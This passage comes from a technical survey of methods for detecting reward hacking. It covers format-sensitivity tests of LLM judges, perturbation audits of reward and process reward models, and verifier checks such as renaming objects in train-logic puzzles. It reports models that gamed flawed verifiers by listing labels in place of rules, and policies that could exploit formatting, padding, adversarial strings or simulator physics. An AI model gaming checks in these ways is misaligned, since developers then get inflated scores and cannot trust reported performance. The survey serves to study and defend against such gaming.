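Most audit failures occurred in heavily compressed summaries, where the NLI model handles changes in information density poorly. Akter and colleagues recommend extra checks when the compression ratio is above 0.5 or the entailment probability is below 0.75. People can inspect 50 outputs per checkpoint, or a program can check that the summary keeps names and key phrases. With human inspection, the weak audit's false-positive rate fell from 14.8% to 4.2%, and its recall fell from 82.1% to 76.8%. But Akter and colleagues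 define the compression ratio as the original's length divided by the summary's. This ratio is above 1 whenever the summary is shorter than the original, so the 0.5 threshold would trigger extra checks for every summary.

### Side effects of rewriting

Even a perfect check on meaning would not show that a variant changed only what it was supposed to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this problem by testing whether beginning a film review with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite all the reviews so that those beginning with a vowel began with a consonant, and vice versa, and to change nothing else.

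When GPT-4o rewrote a review so that it no longer started with a vowel, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after this rewrite. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, correctly shows that the first letter made no difference. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

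EST compares an original with a single rewrite, so it is open to this bias. The audits are unlikely to help, since correcting a text's typos doesn't change its meaning. Suppose a language model writes the content variants of the concise summary, and its polishing adds 0.12 to their scores. Δcnt would fall from 0.15 to 0.03, G would rise from 0.35 to 0.73, and the test would wrongly flag the summary. The risk is lower for format variants if a simple program makes them, because a program that only strips out headers and bullets doesn't correct anything else.

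Rewriting twice could remove much of the bias. The test would compare the plain version with a third text, in which the language model had put the formatting back, instead of with the original. Reber and colleagues prove that their method estimates the average effect of an attribute without bias if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward separately from the attribute. When they increased the number of typos, the estimate from single rewrites became increasingly biased, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

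It is less clear that double rewriting would work for EST, because side effects cancel on average over many texts, whereas EST produces a verdict on each one. The first assumption is also doubtful for layout, because removing a header only deletes words, but adding one means writing a new heading. If a policy has found a peculiar layout that the judge overrates, a language model that puts "some formatting" back may not reproduce it. Double rewriting is therefore better suited to measuring a judge's general preference for headers than to deciding whether a particular summary exploited that preference.

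### What content sensitivity measures

A more basic difficulty is that the audits require content variants, like format variants, to keep the original's meaning. A content variant that passes has therefore changed the wording but not the content in the ordinary sense. Akter and colleagues also tried shifting between formal and casual language, reordering sentences, and adding or removing connectives such as "however". These changes passed the same audits, so they too affect only how the meaning is expressed.

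This makes G hard to interpret. A judge that graded substance well would give a paraphrase the same score as the original, so Δcnt would be close to zero. If that judge also slightly favored headers, G would be close to 1 for every output with headers, including honest ones. In the paper's example, if the judge became less sensitive to paraphrase and Δcnt for the concise summary fell from 0.15 to 0.01, G would rise from 0.35 to 0.89. The test would then flag a good summary even though the judge had improved.

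The reverse can happen when a policy games the judge with wording. Suppose needless technical terms raise an answer's score. Rewriting the answer in plain language lowers the score by 0.30, and changing its layout lowers it by 0.10. G is then only 0.25, because the formula counts the effect of the jargon as sensitivity to content.

Exploits of this kind are realistic. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and compared the choices of four reward models with those of human annotators. When the feature was jargon or vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. A policy trained against such a model could learn to write in jargon, and the content variants would make its answers look more honest.

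Δcnt may still be useful as a rough clue. Rewording a precise, concise text will often make it slightly worse, and rewording a padded one may improve it, which fits the two summaries' scores of +0.15 and −0.12. Removing the content variants also lowered the F1 of Akter and colleagues' full detector from 0.734 to 0.717, so the variants seem to help a little. But Δcnt measures how well an output survives paraphrase, which depends on who or what does the paraphrasing, and it does not separate style from substance.

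To measure sensitivity to substance, a test would have to change the substance. It could delete the main finding from a summary or reverse a claim, keep the layout and length the same, and check whether the score falls. Some of the alterations Froger and colleagues used to test their verifier were of this kind, meant to change its verdict. The audit would then have to confirm that the meaning had changed as intended. If deleting the main finding lowered the concise summary's score by 0.40, its G would be 0.08/0.48, or 0.17. If the same deletion lowered the padded summary's score by only 0.05, its G would be 0.31/0.36, or 0.86. G would then compare the effect of layout on the score with the effect of information, which is much closer to the purpose of the test.

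### Formatting that helps the reader

EST treats any points an output earns through its layout as undeserved, but layout can make a text better. For example, a numbered recipe is easier to follow than the same steps in one long paragraph. Akter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and find gaming somewhat harder to detect when a model is following instructions, since a model that adds useful headers may have improved its answer.

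Suppose turning the recipe into a paragraph lowers both the judge's score and the recipe's true value to a cook by 0.20, while rewording it lowers the judge's score by 0.05. The score drop for the layout change is exactly right, but G is 0.80 and the test flags the recipe. The audits cannot prevent this mistake because the paragraph contains every ingredient and step, so each version entails the other.

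*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both human labellers and GPT-4 favoured answers with lists and bold type. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. That preference could partly reflect other qualities of the structured answers, since a writer who organises an answer carefully may also be more careful with the facts.

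Bharadwaj and colleagues' generated pairs are better evidence because the two answers in each pair differed mainly in formatting. Reward models and people both strongly favoured structured answers, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features tested. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models to disfavour structure, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. A developer who treated an evaluator's every response to formatting as an error could make the evaluator worse in the same way.

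Tidy formatting can sway people too, so their preference for lists doesn't prove that lists are better. To compare the judge's response to a layout change with that of careful readers, a developer can have those readers grade a sample of originals and their format variants, subtract the average change in their grades from Δfmt, and treat only the remainder as suspicious. In the recipe example, the remainder is zero. This requires much less human grading than grading every output.

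### What the detectability theorem proves

Akter and colleagues support the test with a theorem that has two stated premises. The theorem links G to J(y) − H(y), the gap between an output's judge score and its true score.

The first condition is that valid variants preserve the true score. If a variant T(y) meets the audit's criteria, H(y) and H(T(y)) differ by at most δ, with probability at least 1 − α. As the recipe shows, this is stricter than requiring the same meaning, because H stands for human preference and people may prefer one layout to another.

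The second premise is that the audit classifies variants as valid or invalid with an accuracy of at least 1 − β.

The theorem then states that if G is above τ,

expected J(y) − H(y) ≥ τ/(1 − τ) × Δcnt − δ − β × M,

where M is the largest change in score that any variant produces. At a threshold of 0.6, τ/(1 − τ) is 1.5. So with perfect audits, the judge should have overrated any flagged output by at least 1.5 times Δcnt.

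The proof begins by rearranging G > τ into

Δfmt > τ/(1 − τ) × (Δcnt + ε).

This is valid only if the denominator of G is positive, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. In the earlier case, where Δfmt was −0.23 and Δcnt was +0.10, G was about 1.8, and the theorem would give a gap of at least 0.15 even though the layout had lowered the score.

The next step splits the gap into two parts. Let T(y) be a format variant. Since H changes by at most δ,

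J(y) − H(y) ≥ [J(y) − J(T(y))] + [J(T(y)) − H(T(y))] − δ.

The first bracket is Δfmt, which the previous step bounded. The second is the judge's error on the reformatted text. The theorem's conclusion follows only if the second bracket is at least zero, that is, if the judge does not underrate the reformatted text. Akter and colleagues do not state this premise, and it does not follow from their two stated premises. Those limit how much a variant changes the true score and how often the audit is wrong, but they do not limit the judge's errors.

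A small example shows that the theorem fails without the extra premise. Suppose the audits are perfect, so α, β and δ are all zero, and ε is negligible.

| Text | True score H | Judge's score J | J − H |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Format variant | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Content variant | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Δfmt is 0.2 and Δcnt is 0.1, so G is 0.67 and the test flags the original. The theorem implies that the judge overrated the original by at least 0.15, but the judge actually underrated it by 0.1.

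If a judge lowers every text's score by 0.3, J − H also falls by 0.3 for every text, but Δfmt, Δcnt and G stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores. G therefore cannot be used to tell whether a judge's scores are too high overall, and no proof from the same premises can get around this. Any theorem that uses G to conclude that the scores are too high must also assume something about their overall level, and that J and H are on the same scale.

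Once we add the premise that the judge does not underrate the reformatted text on average, the argument works and gives a simpler result. With perfect audits,

J(y) − H(y) ≥ Δfmt.

The judge has overrated the output by at least as many points as the output lost through reformatting. If the audits are imperfect, we have to subtract an allowance for their errors from this figure. That allowance should include α, which is missing from Akter and colleagues' bound, because in rare cases the true score may change by more than δ.

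The simpler result doesn't include G or Δcnt. The original theorem includes them because it replaces Δfmt with a smaller number, which weakens the guarantee. For the padded summary, Δcnt is −0.12, so the theorem's lower bound on the overrating is 1.5 × −0.12, or −0.18, which means the judge could still have underrated the summary. The simpler bound shows that the judge overrated it by at least 0.31. The theorem therefore supports looking at Δfmt but not dividing by the sum of the two changes, so any case for the ratio has to come from experiments.

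Developers can check the added premise by having people grade some of the reformatted texts on the judge's scale. If the judge underrates those texts by 0.3 on average, as in the example, the lower bound on the gap falls from 0.2 to −0.1, which matches the gap in the table.

A weaker conclusion holds without the added premise. If the audits are perfect, J − H is exactly Δfmt higher for the original than for the reformatted text. In the example, J − H is −0.3 for the reformatted text and −0.1 for the original, so the layout added 0.2 points to the judge's score without improving quality, even though that score was still too low.

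This comparison fits Akter and colleagues' definition of proxy gaming better than their theorem does, because the definition concerns a rise in J without a matching rise in H. If a policy used to write like the format variant and learned during training to write like the original, its score would have risen from 0.5 to 0.7 while its quality stayed at 0.8. That would be proxy gaming, and the flag would be correct even though the theorem's bound is false. But a developer needs outputs from an earlier checkpoint to know how the policy used to write, because the variants don't show this.

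## Perturbation tests on reward models and judges

EST checks whether a given output's score comes from its layout. Other tests examine the evaluator directly to see whether a policy could exploit it for unearned points, and a developer can run them before training anything.

Whether a judge is exploitable and whether it has overrated a particular answer are questions that can have different answers. A judge that adds a point for bullet points is exploitable even if every answer it has graded so far is in plain paragraphs. A judge that passes every test may still overrate a particular answer for a reason nobody thought to test.

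Testing the evaluator avoids some of EST's difficulties. Benchmarks contain many pairs of answers in which people or an answer key have already identified the better one, so a tester can change the pair and check whether the evaluator still picks the better answer. A few bad rewrites also matter less because the result is an average over many pairs rather than a judgment of one output.

### Does the better answer still win?

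*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Some transformations add irrelevant text or punctuation without changing the original words. Others imitate the noise of ordinary use, such as typos, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, three of which were language models that read both answers and chose one.

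The test compared rankings instead of scores because few changes leave an answer exactly as good as before. Stray quotation marks make an answer slightly worse, so a lower score might be fair. But if the same quotation marks are added to two answers, the better one should still rank higher.

All ten models lost accuracy, and under some transformations they did worse than chance. RewardBench's mathematics pairs are also flawed, because the better answer always puts its final result in a box and the worse one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Format therefore explained a good part of that model's apparent skill, but not all of it, since guessing would give only 50%. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead over the other six classifiers after 18 of the 28 transformations.

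A test that checks only rankings can miss a bias that affects both answers equally. Suppose a judge gives a good answer 6 and a bad one 5, and adds 2 to any answer with bullet points. If both answers have bullet points, the scores are 8 and 7, and the judge passes the test. But the bad answer with bullet points also beats the good answer without them, by 7 to 6, and a policy can use bullet points whenever they raise its score. To detect this weakness, a test has to change only the worse answer or measure changes in the scores themselves. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically.

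They also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On difficult chat questions, the penalty reduced the accuracy drop caused by the transformations from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, even though most of the transformations were not paraphrases. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the transformed ones rose from 54.1% to 57.7%.

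### Turning score changes into a statistical test

An evaluator can keep the right ranking and still become much less sure of it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measure the evaluator's confidence in the better answer, which they define as

σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)),

the same formula as in the training of reward models. Five of their perturbations add noise to the user's prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant link, and typos. The other five change the style of the answers, through synonyms, greater length, structured formatting, translation into another language, or translation and formatting together.

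For each pair, the test subtracts the confidence after the perturbation from the confidence before it. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If 4 of 999 random rounds give a result at least as extreme, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

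The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A model fails if the decline is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses. The margin is necessary because even a trivial decline becomes significant with enough pairs. Zang and colleagues also correct for the number of tests. Trying 10 perturbations on 26 models takes 260 tests, and about 13 would be significant at the 5% level even if no perturbation had any effect.

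They audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. On the chat questions, their results table marks a significant decline under both families of perturbation for 15 models and under at least one family for 22, although they write that 21 failed under both. Translation significantly lowered confidence in all 22 models that declined, synonyms in 20, and longer answers in only four. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

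Confidence depends on the difference between two scores, so a bonus that both answers receive cancels out, as it does in a ranking. These models may therefore still be sensitive to length, despite the result for length.

A decline in confidence isn't always a mistake either. An answer in a language the user did not write in is usually poor, and the gap between two poor answers may really be smaller. The effect size also measures how consistent a decline is more than how large it is. An average decline of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an effect size of 0.5, while an average decline of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives 0.2.

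To test whether the audit predicts training results, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. With each model, they trained one policy on clean data and another on perturbed data, then had GPT-5 compare the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its perturbed policy tended to do against its clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is encouraging, but choosing models from the extremes tends to strengthen a correlation. They also put the perturbations into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would have discovered the same weaknesses on its own.

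### Searching for a rewrite that reverses the preference

A fixed list of perturbations shows how typical changes affect an evaluator's scores, but training searches for changes that raise the score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to training by searching for a change that makes a reward model prefer the worse answer.

The paraphrase test finds the words that most influence the score, has GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning, and repeats this up to 15 times. Another test adds a sentence of self-criticism to the better answer and a sentence of self-praise to the worse one. The table gives the share of initially correct preferences that each test reversed on 2,312 pairs about harmlessness.

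| Reward model | Initially correct | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The last model's developers had deliberately corrupted its training data to make one word in the prompt act as a trigger, and that word reversed 92.5% of the model's correct preferences.

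If each rewrite had an independent 3.5% chance of reversing a preference, 15 attempts would succeed about 41% of the time, so the 41.0% for the first Skywork model does not mean that a typical paraphrase reverses two preferences in five. The model ranked only 61.9% of the original pairs correctly, which suggests that many were close calls and easy to reverse. The figure still matters for training because a policy gets far more than 15 attempts.

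Some of the changes may also have altered more than the wording. In one published example, the better answer gently suggests that the user drinks to calm down. The paraphrase begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to", and a careful reader might well prefer the original tone. The added sentences are a more doubtful test. A model that rewards self-praise has a real weakness, but a reader could reasonably mark down an answer that includes a warning that it may be misleading, because the warning is a reason to trust it less.

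*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) compared a search guided by the reward model with random changes and changes based on attributes that might affect the model's scores. All three methods found bad answers that the model overrated, but only the guided search was effective at finding good answers that the model underrated. Overrated bad answers are the greater concern in proxy gaming, so the limits of simple perturbations may matter less for detecting it than for checking an evaluator's general accuracy.

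*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also trains a detector on the reward model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder first re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small classifier then uses the differences in these features between the two answers to predict whether the pair is an original or one that the search has reversed. For paraphrases on the first Skywork model, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time, while the same classifier using the raw activations was right 50.9% of the time, which is about chance.

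This again tests individual cases, but without rewriting each one. However, the detector may rely partly on GPT-4o's writing style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72.5% and AUROC from 0.988 to 0.896. With new added sentences, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1%, but AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.975. The detector still ranked those pairs well, and most of the accuracy loss came from a threshold that no longer fitted. A policy's own exploits may resemble neither model's paraphrases.

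### What else a rewrite changes

Reber and colleagues showed that a language model rewriting a text for one purpose also tidies it, for example by correcting typos. Comparing pairs of rewritten answers protects against this only if tidying raises both scores equally. Suppose a reward model gives a careful answer 2.0 and a careless one 1.5. If tidying adds 0.1 to the careful answer and 0.8 to the careless one, the ranking reverses. A tester would then mistake the reward model's response to better spelling for sensitivity to paraphrase.

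The problem also occurs when researchers don't plant errors. Reber and colleagues had a language model reverse the sentiment of conversations from a common preference dataset, then reverse it back. The scores did not return to their original distribution, which they would have done if the rewrites had changed only the sentiment.

Double rewriting suits tests of evaluators because it compares one rewrite with another, so the incidental tidying that comes with rewriting cancels out on average. To measure the effect of headers, a tester can take answers that have headers and remove and then restore them, or take answers that lack headers and add and then remove them.

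These two groups of answers can give quite different results, and Reber and colleagues advise choosing the group that fits the question. For proxy gaming, the answers that start without headers seem more useful, because their average estimates what a policy would gain by adding headers to its current answers. The answers that already have headers show what a policy would lose by removing the headers.

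### Process reward models

A process reward model scores every step, so a policy can affect its score by adding, moving or rewording steps. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models. All three EST authors worked on this study. The team had a language model write 5,000 solutions to mathematics problems, put errors into half, and kept 4,687 after excluding unusable ones. They then inserted steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps that do not depend on each other, or added confident words such as "clearly". None of these changes should affect whether the final answer is correct.

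They measured score inflation (a rise in the score) and the loss of correlation between scores and correctness. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a model gives every correct solution 0.8 and every wrong one 0.4, with equal numbers of each. If inserted steps add 0.1 to every score, the scores are inflated but the correlation stays at 1. If reordering instead raises half the scores in each group by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3, the average stays the same, but some wrong solutions now score 0.7 and some correct ones 0.5, and the correlation falls to about 0.55.

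Inflation matters even when the correlation survives, because a policy can pad its own solutions while the solutions it is compared with stay unpadded.

Shihab and colleagues took the average over all steps as a solution's score. If a solution has k steps and someone inserts m more, the score changes by

m/(k + m) × (average of inserted steps − average of original steps).

If a solution has five steps that average 0.7, inserting two steps that average 0.9 raises the average score by 2/7 × 0.2, or about 0.057, to 0.757. The solution is no better, but the average now includes two easy steps. The formula assumes that the original steps keep their scores. In practice, a process reward model scores each step given the steps before it, so an inserted step can also change the scores of later steps.

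The inflation rates below are the shares of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%. The 0.057 in the example is a rise of 8%, so it would not count.

| Process reward model | Original correlation | Correlation lost: inserted steps | Correlation lost: reordering | Inflation rate: inserted steps | Inflation rate: reordering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
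| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The Math-Shepherd results show why both measures are needed. Inserted steps lowered the model's average score by 0.027, so a developer who looked only at the average might have thought that padding did not raise scores. But the correlation between its scores and correctness fell by a third, and more than a fifth of the solutions gained over 10%. RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores were weakly related to correctness before the test. Confident words had little effect on any model, and reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation no more than neutral filler did.

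The reordering results are less certain. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, compared with 3.6% of the insertions and 1.1% of the changes that added confident words. At the 11.3% rate, reordering all 5,000 solutions would produce about 565 invalid ones, but the team excluded only 313 solutions for any reason, so some broken arguments probably remained in the data. A model would be right to score these lower, but would be penalized for doing so because the correctness label depends only on the final answer.

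Shihab and colleagues attribute Math-Shepherd's loss under reordering to random noise unrelated to correctness. By their formula, the noise would need a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the original scores. But they also report that the scores of wrong solutions drifted upwards while those of correct solutions stayed roughly the same, so the change was related to correctness. This is worse for training than unrelated noise, because reordering helps wrong solutions in particular.

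### Why another study found similar models stable

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and a Skywork process reward model and found that stylistic changes hardly affected either. Rephrasing steps, making them wordier or more concise, and reordering text within a step changed the average score by at most 0.04.

Changes that should have lowered the score had uneven effects. When Tiwari and colleagues altered the numbers in a question but not in its solution, the average score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen and 0.15 for Skywork. Skywork's small response may be partly reasonable, because it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a solution can still reach it if later steps ignore the assumption. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question should have lowered the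 score sharply, but the average drop was only 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. These averages contradict Tiwari and colleagues' description of Skywork as better than Qwen at detecting such mismatches.

They also used the models' gradients to search for meaningless strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the strings raised the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.305 to 0.924. The average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377 for the 7-billion-parameter version, and it fell slightly for Qwen. Eight solutions are too few for precise estimates, but the gap between the two Skywork models is large.

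The stability under stylistic changes seems to conflict with the 47.6% inflation rate that Shihab and colleagues found for Qwen. The results differ partly because Tiwari and colleagues edited the text inside existing steps, while Shihab and colleagues added and moved whole steps. A model can be insensitive to the wording of a step and still respond to the number or order of steps.

The studies also combined the step scores differently. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score for Qwen, which its developers trained to find the first error, and the last step score for Skywork. If five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, and someone inserts two steps that score 0.9 before the last one, the lowest score is still 0.3 and the last is still 0.7, as long as the other scores don't change.

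| Way of combining step scores | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.757 |
| Lowest step | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Last step | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the original steps keep their scores, the inserted steps raise the average but not the score under the lowest-step rule, which the bad third step still determines.

Tiwari and colleagues' checking procedure may also have made the models look somewhat more stable. GPT-4o screened every edit, but people reviewed only those that changed the score by more than 0.5, and removed any with confounding problems. Flawed edits were therefore more likely to be removed if they changed the score a lot. This probably matters less than the other differences, since most of the remaining score changes were far smaller than 0.5.

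Robustness therefore depends on the whole scoring procedure, not just the model inside it. A developer who plans to train on Qwen's average step score should test that average, because good results for its lowest step score are weak evidence of how much padding would raise the average.

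## Perturbation tests on verifiers and simulated environments

Many verifiers ignore wording. A program that compares a final number with an answer key gives the same verdict however the solution is worded, so paraphrasing the solution doesn't test the program. Its mistakes are more likely to be about what counts as success. To find them, a tester can keep the answer fixed, change the task in a way that a real solution would still pass, and rerun the check. When an agent acts in a simulator, the tester can change the simulated world instead.

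### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. A language model must then give a general rule that explains the labels. Here is a small made-up example.

| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
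| train1 | red, blue | East |
| train2 | red, green | East |
| train3 | blue | West |
| train4 | green | West |

A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut is "train1 goes east and train2 goes east", which repeats the labels without explaining them.

The ordinary check, called extensional verification, applies the answer to the four trains. It passes any answer that labels both eastbound trains, and neither of the other two, as eastbound, so both the rule and the list pass.

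Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT) adds another check. A program renames every train and car but leaves the colours and other attributes alone, so the puzzle stays logically identical. It then applies the model's original answer to the renamed trains. The red-car rule still picks out the right two, but the list fails because no trains are called train1 or train2 any more. IPT counts an answer as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails the renamed one.

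The new names should not overlap with the old ones, because if a tester only shuffled the four names, the two eastbound trains would still be named train1 and train2 one time in six, and the list would pass.

IPT never flags a general rule as a shortcut, because renaming the objects doesn't change the results of an answer that contains no names. Testing answers on new trains can wrongly penalize a general rule. For example, "trains with two cars go east" also fits all four trains and is a fair conclusion from them. If the puzzle's author had red cars in mind, a new train with only one car, a red one, would count against that answer, even though it passes IPT.

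On the other hand, testing on new trains can expose a shortcut that renaming misses. For example, the answer "a train goes east if it has a red car and a blue car, or a red car and a green car" still lists the eastbound trains, but by description instead of by name. It passes both checks because the colours keep their names, which makes it a stable exploit. The puzzles ask for a minimal rule, so limiting the answer's length would help to exclude it.

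### Which models listed the labels

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. They compared models trained with and without RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), which trains on answers that a verifier has checked. They had to presume whether OpenAI used RLVR to train its models. "Solved" in the table means the answer passed the renamed check.

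| Model | Solved, hard tier | Shortcuts, medium tier | Shortcuts, hard tier | Shortcuts, all tiers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 23 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 147 | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
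| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0–14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary check would have ranked these models incorrectly. GPT-5 Nano would have appeared to solve about 77% of the hardest puzzles, compared with 50% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 Nano found a real rule for only 3% of them.

Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others looked more like rules, such as GPT-5's rule that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. A person skimming the answers could easily miss this kind of shortcut, but IPT catches it because the test renames the cars too.

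Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. No model without RLVR took a shortcut, but neither did three that were trained with it: OLMo-3 32B, OLMo-3 7B and GPT-5 Mini at low effort. The lack of shortcuts in the three Ministral models without RLVR is also weak evidence, because their syntax scores suggest that only about half of their answers were valid logic programs, and an invalid program cannot pass either check.

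The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more informative because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 but more RLVR. OLMo-3.1 took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 took none. We would expect this if a model gradually finds the flaw in a verifier during training, although 13 in 1,000 is small.

Shortcuts became more common as puzzles got harder, with over 90% of them across all models in the top two difficulty tiers. GPT-5 Nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, but GPT-5 Mini shows the same pattern. GPT-5 Mini also took more shortcuts when it used more reasoning effort. But the share of hard puzzles it solved without a shortcut rose from 8% to 44% at the same time, so the extra effort went into both finding rules and taking shortcuts. Perhaps a model looks for a rule first and falls back on a list if it can't find one, and more reasoning gives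 it more time to think of the list.

### Training with each check

The comparison between models cannot show that a flawed check causes shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary check and the other using the renamed check, and kept everything else the same. The maximum reward was 10.

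In the run with the ordinary check, the answers earned similar rewards under both checks until about step 250. After that, the ordinary reward kept rising while the reward under the renamed check levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, that would mean about 35% of the answers were shortcuts. In the run with the renamed check, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

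This is strong evidence that the ordinary check taught the model to list labels, since the runs differed only in which check they used. Several runs for each check would make the evidence stronger, because the step at which a policy finds a shortcut may depend on chance. The near-zero gap shows that the model did not learn to refer to objects by name, but it does not rule out other shortcuts. An answer that lists each eastbound train's colours would earn the same reward under both checks and leave no gap.

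Renaming takes almost no effort, so a developer who trains on puzzles like these has little reason not to use it. But Helff and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle, and most tasks have no names that a program can swap so cleanly.

### Verifiers for numbers and code

Mathematical answers allow a similar guarantee. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites the answers in an answer key in ways that cannot change their value; 1/2 might become 0.5, for instance. A verifier that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong, and nobody has to grade the answer to establish this. If a rewrite must change the value, a verifier that accepts it has certainly accepted a wrong answer.

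*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports an audit of this kind in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites of correct answers. Wrongly rejecting correct answers slows training, whereas wrongly accepting incorrect ones can give a policy unearned reward. The audit also found a verifier that accepted off-by-one answers whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect, since 1 is 0.01% of 10,000. That tolerance is sensible for a measured length but not for a count of prime numbers.

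The results of such tests depend on which wrong answers are chosen. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested a verifier for tasks that agents carry out on a command line. The verifier rejected all 9,260 outputs in which a number differed from the correct one by more than the allowed tolerance, which mostly confirms that it applies its own tolerance correctly. A separate audit of 1,200 altered outputs found nine verdicts that disagreed with the labels. In two of these, the verifier wrongly accepted outputs that were off by a single unit and fell within the tolerance, so the error came from the tolerance rather than the program applying it.

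The natural perturbation test for code is to run a submitted program on new inputs. A program that returns memorised answers to the visible tests will fail. But someone has to decide the correct output for each new input, and that person can be wrong or the task can be ambiguous. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these apparent errors by the original tests were real. Another study in the survey found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. A developer who used such tests to detect gaming would wrongly flag many legitimate programs.

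### Changing a simulated world

In a simulator, the physics and rules help determine the score, so a policy can exploit errors in either. Suppose a reward function scores a simulated robot by how far it walks. The simulator calculates movement in short time steps, and when a foot sinks slightly into the floor between steps, the program pushes it out. A policy might learn to turn those pushes into forward motion. Halving the time step should hardly affect a normal walking gait, but it would weaken the pushes. If the robot's score collapsed after this change, the developer would have good reason to suspect that the policy relied on the pushes.

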